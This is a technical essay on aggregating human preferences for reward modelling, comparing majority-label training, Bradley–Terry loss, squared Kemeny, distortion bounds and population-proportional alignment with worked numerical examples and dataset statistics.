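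Each "majority" in this theorem is one person's choice. Suppose one of ten responses is the population's Condorcet winner, beating each of the others 60–40, and a different random annotator labels each pair. The winner takes all nine of its recorded comparisons only 1% of the time (0.6 to the power of 9), or 13% of the time if the splits are 80–20. If it loses any of them, the theorem doesn't apply to the response that the population prefers.

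When one annotator ranks all the responses to a prompt, the labels for that prompt contain no cycle and unrestricted rewards reproduce the ranking, but the ranking reflects only that annotator's preferences. Xiao and colleagues cite OpenAI's procedure, in which labellers ranked between four and nine responses.

The theorem also depends on unrestricted rewards. Suppose a dataset contains many near-duplicates of each of the six candidates in the first section's example, and a random annotator labels each pair once. About two thirds of the labels between duplicates of a and duplicates of b favour a. A linear reward must give all the duplicates of a candidate nearly the same score, so the total loss is close to the ordinary loss on the full votes, and the minimiser again puts c' below c. PMC with respect to the recorded labels doesn't rule this out, because those labels contradict each other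 and PMC then requires nothing.

### What public datasets hold

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, list one annotator per prompt for Anthropic's HH dataset and PRISM. HelpSteer2 has three to five annotators per pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). MultiPref has four, two crowdworkers and two experts. The Habermas Machine data that Nasipuri and colleagues used have five people per question. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two annotators per response and counted reward models as annotators for some of its data.

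| Labels per pair | Wrong majority, 60–40 split | Wrong majority, 80–20 split | All agree although 5% dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| 3 | 35% | 10% | 86% |
| 5 | 32% | 6% | 77% |
| 10 (ties broken at random) | 27% | 2% | 60% |

On a 60–40 split, five labels are only slightly better than one. Small panels work well only where opinion is lopsided.

The total number of annotators matters too, because Hoeffding's bound assumes that each label on a pair comes from a different, randomly chosen person. HH had 115 annotators, fewer than the 231 the bound requires for one 60–40 pair.

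Zhang and colleagues released Community Alignment, a dataset with more overlap, in which at least ten people answered each of 2,582 prompts. But each person picked the best of four responses and didn't rank the other three. A comparison of responses x and y therefore counts only the people who picked one of them, and the recorded majority favors whichever response more people picked. These majorities can never form a cycle, and like leximax plurality, they can miss a Condorcet winner that few people put first.

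### Labelling fewer pairs

Ge and colleagues acknowledge that collecting complete rankings is infeasible in practice and suggest two ways to approximate the majorities and unanimous pairs that LCPO needs.

Sampling pairs can reduce the number of labels needed. If 2,000 responses have a majority ranking, a standard sorting algorithm can find it from about 20,000 well-chosen pairs instead of all 1,999,000. But it can't confirm that the ranking exists, because majorities can prefer x to y and y to z without a majority preferring x to z. If everyone prefers x to y and y to z, then everyone prefers x to z, so some unanimous pairs need no labels.

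Sampling pairs at random gives only approximate Copeland scores. If all the majority labels are right, comparing a response with 185 random rivals estimates the share of rivals it beats to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is enough to separate strong responses from weak ones, but not to reliably order neighbours in the ranking, which may differ by a single win.

The other is to complete each voter's ranking with a fitted linear reward, as mentioned in the section on LCPO. This can greatly reduce the number of labels each voter has to give. The number of voters needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of pairs, so by Hoeffding's bound, 956 voters are enough to get all 1,999,000 majorities right when every split is 60–40. If each voter labelled every pair, that would take 1.9 billion labels. Fitting a reward with ten features to 100 comparisons per voter reduces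 the total to 95,600.

However, the completed rankings would contain errors. With randomly directed comparisons and perfectly consistent voters, each fitted vector would misorder about one new pair in twenty. Most errors would fall on pairs that the voter finds close, and a few are enough to make the completed rankings disagree on a pair that all the voters actually rank the same way.

Fitting a vector to each voter is much harder with features taken from a language model. The median annotator made 67 comparisons in Community Alignment and 19 in PRISM, while HH doesn't identify its annotators, so nobody can fit separate vectors to them. With 2,048 features, 67 comparisons leave at least 1,981 directions undetermined, and the fitting method's defaults set the vector in those directions. If the method pulls each voter's vector towards the average, voters look more alike than they are, and LCPO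 enforces seemingly unanimous preferences that some of them don't hold.

A developer could instead pool everyone's labels and train a model to predict the vote share on any pair from its features. The model has to predict each pair directly so that it can represent cycles. It can't be a single linear score, because fitting one to the pooled votes is ordinary Bradley–Terry training. A simple model of this kind has one weight for every pair of features, or about 2.1 million weights for 2,048 features. It saves labels only if it replaces more comparisons than it has weights.

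### Majority labels or soft labels

Xiao and colleagues say the main limitation of majority labels is that they require many more labellers and much more data. Majority labels also discard information that the developer has already paid for. The alternative is a soft label, which records the share of annotators who chose x. With the Bradley–Terry loss and the same number of labels on each pair, training on soft labels is the same as training on the individual votes, so it has the same PO and PMC violations.

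A richer model can make better use of the shares. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can express disagreement only by shrinking the reward gap. Their model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

P(x over y) = Φ((r(x) − r(y)) / √(s(x)² + s(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

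In the five-voter example from the majority-label section, three voters rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training puts b first. The new model can match all the vote shares almost exactly if a has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, while b and c have means near zero and tiny standard deviations. It then predicts 60% for a over b, 60% for a over c and nearly 100% for b over c, and its means follow the majority ranking. Whenever the model fits every vote share, its means agree with every majority, so PMC holds. It can't fit every profile, though, because the means can never form a cycle.

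Comparisons alone don't determine the model, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves the predictions unchanged. Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two labels to each response, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. In their experiments, these labels came from another reward model or a language model acting as judge, which avoids extra human annotation but brings in that model's preferences. On MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM, their method outperformed the alternatives they tested, both as a reward model and in training language models.

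### How often the majorities form a ranking

PMC doesn't constrain the ranking if the majorities contain a cycle, even when the estimates are perfect. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that with three or more annotators, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

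Their first theorem assumes that every ranking is equally likely and that annotators choose independently. With three annotators, any three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples with independent results, so the chance of at least one cycle is above 43%.

The second theorem allows some responses to be better than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second from the rest in the same way, and so on. The result still holds if all the weights stay between two fixed positive bounds. Under the same assumptions, a Condorcet winner becomes rare. With three annotators, its probability is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses.

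The theorems don't justify Liu and colleagues' conclusion that reward models will very probably fail to capture human preferences. In the second model, the share of the population that prefers x to y is x's weight divided by the sum of the two weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the weights differ, the majority always prefers the response with the larger weight, so the population's majority preferences contain no cycle. The cycles in the theorem come from having few annotators, and for any fixed set of responses they disappear as more people vote. In the first model, every pair is an exact tie in the population, so the recorded majorities are coin flips however many people vote.

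Real disagreement can also produce cycles that more annotation won't remove. Liu and colleagues estimate that about 6% of all possible mixtures of the six rankings of three responses produce a cycle.

Real votes give a more direct indication. *BallotRank* (2026) reports how often a Condorcet winner exists in political elections and in polls on a free online voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) reports the same for a broader collection that includes sports results and city rankings.

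| Votes | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|
| 538 US ranked-choice elections | 99.6% |
| 1,070 Scottish council elections | 98.7% |
| 22,309 online polls | 73.6% |
| Broader collection, overall | 86% |
| Broader collection, city rankings only | 37% |

An election without a clear winner can have a tie instead of a cycle. In the broader collection, another 8% of elections overall, and 28% of the city rankings, have a candidate that loses to nobody but ties with someone. In the remaining 6% of elections overall and 35% of the city rankings, every candidate loses to another, so there must be a cycle. These figures are lower bounds on how often cycles occur, because an election with a clear winner can still have a cycle among the other candidates.

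None of these votes concern AI responses, and the number of alternatives matters. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three alternatives but only 59% of the time with 50. Most prompts in preference datasets have two to four responses, so cycles within a prompt may well be uncommon.

A large dataset will still probably contain some cycles. If only 1% of prompts had a cycle, a set of 500 independent prompts would include at least one 99% of the time, and PMC would then require nothing of the dataset as a whole. For the axiom to be useful, a developer has to apply it prompt by prompt or drop only some of the majorities in each cycle, as LP2 does.

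## What majority rule gives up: preference strength, proportionality and continuity

Even with perfect data and a feasible majority ranking, a developer may not want the ranking that PMC requires. In the earlier example, 51% of voters have the vector (1, 0) and 49% have (0, 1), so PMC over all directions permits only (1, 0). If two of every hundred voters move from the first group to the second, it permits only (0, 1), a turn of 90 degrees. Hollender and Kraiczy call this a discontinuous requirement and suggest that in many applications people may prefer something in between. Bradley–Terry training on ideal data gives (0.51, 0.49) before the switch and (0.49, 0.51) after it, a turn of about two degrees.

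The jump also magnifies sampling error. In a random panel of 101 people from this population, the population's smaller group would be the majority about 42% of the time, and PMC would then require that group's vector.

The two vectors are at right angles, so the groups disagree on half of all comparison directions. The table shows how often each learned vector contradicts a voter's preference if all directions are equally common.

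| Learned vector | Overruled, 51% group | Overruled, 49% group | Average over voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), as PMC requires | 0% | 50% | 24.5% |
| (0.51, 0.49), Bradley–Terry | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.0% |

PMC's vector saves half a percentage point overall, and the smaller group bears every loss.

### Averaging rankings

Kemeny's 1959 article proposed a second rule, which researchers then mostly ignored until Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024) revived it in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*. For each voter, the rule counts the pairs on which a ranking disagrees with that voter and squares the count. It then picks the ranking with the smallest total. This rule behaves like a mean, whereas Kemeny's usual rule behaves like a median. Because of the squaring, a voter's tenth disagreement adds 19 times as much to the total as the first, so the rule avoids putting all the losses on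 one group.

Lederer and colleagues illustrate squared Kemeny with six hotels, ranked once by price and once by user score. The two rankings disagree on ten pairs. With 70% of the weight on price, squared Kemeny agrees with the price ranking on seven of the ten, while Kemeny's rule returns the price ranking unchanged. When there are only two different rankings, squared Kemeny divides the disputed pairs in proportion to the weights, up to rounding. They proved that no other rule does this while treating all candidates alike, changing continuously and satisfying a form of separability that LCPO lacks.

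The same idea applies to directions, because the share of comparisons on which two linear rewards disagree is proportional to the angle between them. In the 51–49 example, the squared rule gives a vector 44.1 degrees from the larger group's, almost the same vector as Bradley–Terry training gives. The two methods differ more when the split is more uneven. With an 80–20 split, the squared rule agrees with the minority on 20% of the disputed comparisons, Bradley–Terry training on about 16%, and PMC on none.

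The guarantee is much weaker with more than two rankings. Lederer and colleagues found cases in which squared Kemeny returns the exact reverse of a ranking that about 17% of voters hold. Computing the rule is NP-hard even with four voters, although they were able to compute it for up to 80 alternatives with their solver.

Squared Kemeny satisfies PO when every ranking is available, but not with linear rewards. In the twenty-candidate example from the section on Kemeny's rule, reversing candidates 1 and 2 creates four disagreements with each of the six voters, for a squared total of 96. Reversing a group of three instead creates six disagreements with each of five voters, for a total of 180. The squared rule therefore also ranks 2 above 1, even though every voter prefers 1.

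### How much people care

PMC requires the vector (1, 0) whether the first group has 51% of the voters or 99%. The size of a majority doesn't affect the output of any C1 rule either. Kemeny's rule and the Bradley–Terry loss use vote counts, but these measure how many people prefer a response, not how strongly they prefer it.

Suppose 51% of people get a benefit of 0.1 from response x and nothing from y, while 49% get a benefit of 1 from y and nothing from x. The majority's choice, x, gives an average benefit of 0.051. Response y would give 0.49, nearly ten times as much.

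Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) study this kind of loss in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for each response. A method's distortion is the highest attainable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. In the classic version of the problem, where people always vote for what they prefer, every Condorcet consistent rule has infinite distortion. In the example with seven candidates around the origin, all three voters rank f second, and f is the Condorcet winner. If each voter benefits only from their first choice, f's average utility is zero, so the distortion is infinite. Borda count also has infinite distortion.

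Gölz and colleagues get finite bounds by assuming that people choose with some randomness. A person chooses x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where u is that person's utility and β measures how reliably they choose. Gölz and colleagues suggest β ≈ 4.6, at which someone with the strongest possible preference picks the wrong response 1% of the time.

In the example with x and y, people in the larger group would then choose x only 61% of the time, because their preference is weak. Response y would get 68% of the labels even though 51% of people prefer x. The noise in the labels therefore reflects how strong people's preferences are. A developer who asked everyone repeatedly and kept each person's most common answer would remove the noise, and x would win again.

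### Bounds on lost welfare

Noisy votes don't reveal strength perfectly, because the curve σ flattens out. A preference ten times as strong doesn't move the vote share ten times as far from one half. Gölz and colleagues use this to prove that, if each person labels one pair, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) · (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)),

when there are many alternatives. At β ≈ 4.6, D is about 2.34.

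In the proof, a minority gets a utility of 1 from response a and nothing from the others, while the majority gets a small utility from every response except a. If β ≈ 4.6, the minority is 18.7% of the population and the small utility is 0.1, then comparisons between any two responses split 50–50. No method can identify a from these comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.187 and that of every other response is 0.081.

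Gölz and colleagues compare standard RLHF with Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which trains the language model without assigning each response a reward score. NLHF looks for a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats in expected vote share. If there is a Condorcet winner and no limit on how far training may move the model, NLHF always gives that response.

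| Method | Worst-case distortion, no limit on changing the model | With a limit |
|---|---|---|
| NLHF | D | D |
| Standard RLHF | at most D²; at least about β when β is large | grows at least exponentially with β |

RLHF does worse under a limit because the fitted rewards depend on which pairs people compared. If most comparisons involve a response that the limit keeps rare, the rewards fit that response well but can misorder the ones the model chooses between. If the two responses in a pair aren't sampled independently, RLHF's distortion has no bound.

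A bound for majority-label training follows from an argument by Gölz and colleagues, though they don't state it. They show that when x gets at least half the votes against y, y's average utility is at most D times x's. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes against every other response, so choosing it has a distortion of at most D, which is the best any method can guarantee. A response with the highest Copeland score either beats each rival or beats another response that beats that rival, so its distortion is at most D². These bounds assume that the rule can put the winner first, which a linear reward may be unable to do.

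All of this requires that annotators share a common utility scale and choose equally reliably. A careful annotator with weak preferences produces the same labels as a careless one with strong preferences, so the model can overestimate how strong the careful annotator's preferences are.

### Giving each group its share

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, so in the 51–49 case it could give the larger group's favourite response 51% of the time and the smaller group's 49%. With two responses, the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss can produce this split. It gives a reward gap of ln(51/49), or about 0.04, and if the original model gives both responses equally often, the standard training objective with a reward weight of 1 yields exactly 51% and 49%. A larger weight favours the majority more. Training on majority labels instead makes the reward gap grow without bound, so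 the smaller group's response almost disappears.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) extend proportionality to more than two responses, using only pairwise vote shares. They try to give each response a probability close to the share of the population that ranks it first.

Pairwise votes don't determine those shares. Suppose a third of people rank three responses a, b, c, a third b, a, c, and a third c, a, b. Then a beats b, a beats c and b beats c, each by two thirds to one third. The votes would be the same if two thirds ranked them a, b, c and one third c, b, a, but nobody would then have b as a favourite. The method deals with this in two steps:

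1. For each response, find its lowest vote share against any rival, and call it u. Everyone whose favourite is that response votes for it in every pair, so its group can't be larger than u. Here u is 2/3 for a and 1/3 for b and c.
2. Divide each u by the sum of all of them, and use the results as probabilities. This gives 1/2 for a and 1/4 for b and c.

Each group then gets at least its true share divided by the sum of the u's. The sum here is 4/3, so every group gets at least three quarters of its true share, whichever of the two populations is the real one. With two responses, the sum is always 1, so each group gets exactly its true share.

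The method can also favour compromises. Among the seven candidates around the origin, f gets a 40% probability, although it is nobody's favourite.

Kim and colleagues prove four properties:

- **Monotonicity.** Moving a response up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- **Pareto efficiency.** If everyone prefers x to y, x is at least as likely as y. In fact y gets a probability of zero. This is weaker than PO for a ranking, because if everyone ranks x, y, z, then y and z tie at zero.
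- **Population-proportional alignment.** Every group's favourite gets at least some positive fraction of the group's share. The fraction depends on the votes.
- **Population-bounded manipulability.** A group with share w can't raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting its preferences. For a 49% group the limit is 74.5%.

The third guarantee can be weak. Even if voters split 50–50 on every pair of M responses, half of them may share the same favourite. In that case, no method that uses only the pairwise votes can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share, which is one fifth when there are ten responses.

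### Between proportionality and the Condorcet winner

Kim and colleagues also prove that no method can satisfy both population-proportional alignment and Condorcet consistency, which here means giving the Condorcet winner with probability 1. The 51–49 split is enough to show this, because the majority's preferred response would always be given and the other group's never would.

Their compromise makes each probability proportional to u · exp(κu), where κ ≥ 0. In the 51–49 case, the larger group's response gets 51% at κ = 0, 56% at κ = 10 and 88% at κ = 100. For any fixed κ, the probabilities change continuously with the votes, but the change is steeper when κ is larger. As κ approaches infinity, the method always gives the response with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

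PMC fails at every finite κ. Kim and colleagues say that the limiting rule satisfies it, but their version of PMC allows ties, and every response except the winner ties at zero.

A test of the method used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films from the MovieLens dataset. RLHF's choice won 77.8% of comparisons against a random film and NLHF's won 77.1%, but both left at least one group with nothing. With κ = 0, the proportional method won 59.9%, and every group got at least 49% of its share. A group that misreported its preferences could raise its favourite's probability by 6.1 percentage points on average under RLHF and 1.2 under NLHF, but by less than 0.1 under the proportional method with κ = 1.

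Kim and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and compared the results with direct preference optimisation (DPO). The first task used a question about favourite colours and 1,000 simulated evaluators. The other two used prompts from the Alpaca-GPT4 dataset and simulated groups of 80% and 20%, who disagreed about the answer's level of expertise or friendliness. In the table, "lowest fraction" means the fraction of its share that the worst-served group received.

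| Task | Win rate against original model, proportional (κ = 0) | Win rate, DPO | Lowest fraction, proportional | Lowest fraction, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.09 | 0.00 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.50 | 0.38 |

Only the style task shows a substantial gain in proportionality with little loss elsewhere. On the expertise task, the two methods perform almost the same, and one group still got about a seventh of its share. Kim and colleagues attribute this to noise from GPT-4.1, which classified the answers. They call the results initial evidence. Training takes about as much compute as RLHF and more than DPO.

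Xiao and colleagues propose a stricter axiom, group preference matching. Voters are divided into groups whose votes each fit a Bradley–Terry model, and the response probabilities that match each group's votes are averaged, weighted by group size. Under this definition, the result can depend on how the voters are divided, although Xiao and colleagues say it doesn't. For example, suppose one voter ranks three responses a, b, c and another ranks them c, b, a. As one group, they split every pair evenly, so each response gets one third. As two groups, they give a and c one half each. The result no longer depends on the division if each group's model must also match how often each response comes first, in which case each response's probability is its share of first places.

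Standard reward modelling doesn't match these first-place shares. Of the five voters in the majority-label section, three rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a, so the shares for a, b and c are 60%, 40% and 0%. Turning the Bradley–Terry rewards into probabilities gives about 38%, 51% and 11%. Kim and colleagues' method happens to match the shares exactly here, but no method can always do so from pairwise votes. Xiao and colleagues suggest replacing the vote shares in the Bradley–Terry loss with ratios of first-place shares, which requires people to name a favourite, as they did in Community Alignment.

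### Which of Arrow's conditions these rules drop

By Arrow's theorem, no non-dictatorial rule for three or more options can both respect every unanimous preference and order each pair using only the voters' rankings of that pair. LCPO violates the second condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the seven-candidate example, it ranks p1 above f, although f wins their contest two to one. If those two were the only candidates, LCPO would rank f first. Bradley–Terry training also violates independence. For the five voters above, it ranks b over a, but if c drops out, a wins three to two.

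Arrow's theorem assumes that voters may submit any ranking, but linear rewards can make some rankings impossible. With a single feature, only two rankings are possible, and choosing the one held by more voters respects unanimity and independence without a dictator. With two or more features, there can be three candidates that don't lie on a line in feature space. Voters with linear rewards can rank those three in all six orders, so Arrow's argument applies to them, and any rule that respects unanimity and independence must let one voter decide their order.

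### Where majority rule is the better choice

Majority rule is predictable. When the majority ranking is feasible, anyone can work out what PMC requires by counting votes, without knowing the features, the loss function or how often each pair appeared in training. Small changes in opinion also don't affect the result unless the vote is close to an even split.

It also resists exaggeration. Suppose the 49% group claims a vector 170 degrees from the larger group's, when its real vector is 90 degrees away. The squared Kemeny rule then returns a vector 83 degrees from the larger group's, which overrules the 49% group's real preferences on only about 4% of comparisons, down from 25.5% with honest reporting. Under PMC the group gains nothing by exaggerating, because the result is (1, 0) whatever it claims. Lederer and colleagues note that squared Kemeny also fails a weak form of resistance to misreporting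 that Kemeny's rule satisfies. If people gave numerical scores to show how much they care, they could exaggerate those too.

Sometimes a developer has to choose between two options, such as whether or not a model should refuse a certain kind of request. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for such choices that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets one changed vote break a tie. A 51–49 result is still a weak basis for a decision, but any other rule lacks at least one of these properties.

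Lederer and colleagues accept majority rule for elections and for questions with a true answer that voters estimate with some error. Proportionality makes little sense when a question has a true answer. For example, if 80% of annotators prefer a correct proof to a flawed one, a proportional model would output the flawed proof 20% of the time.
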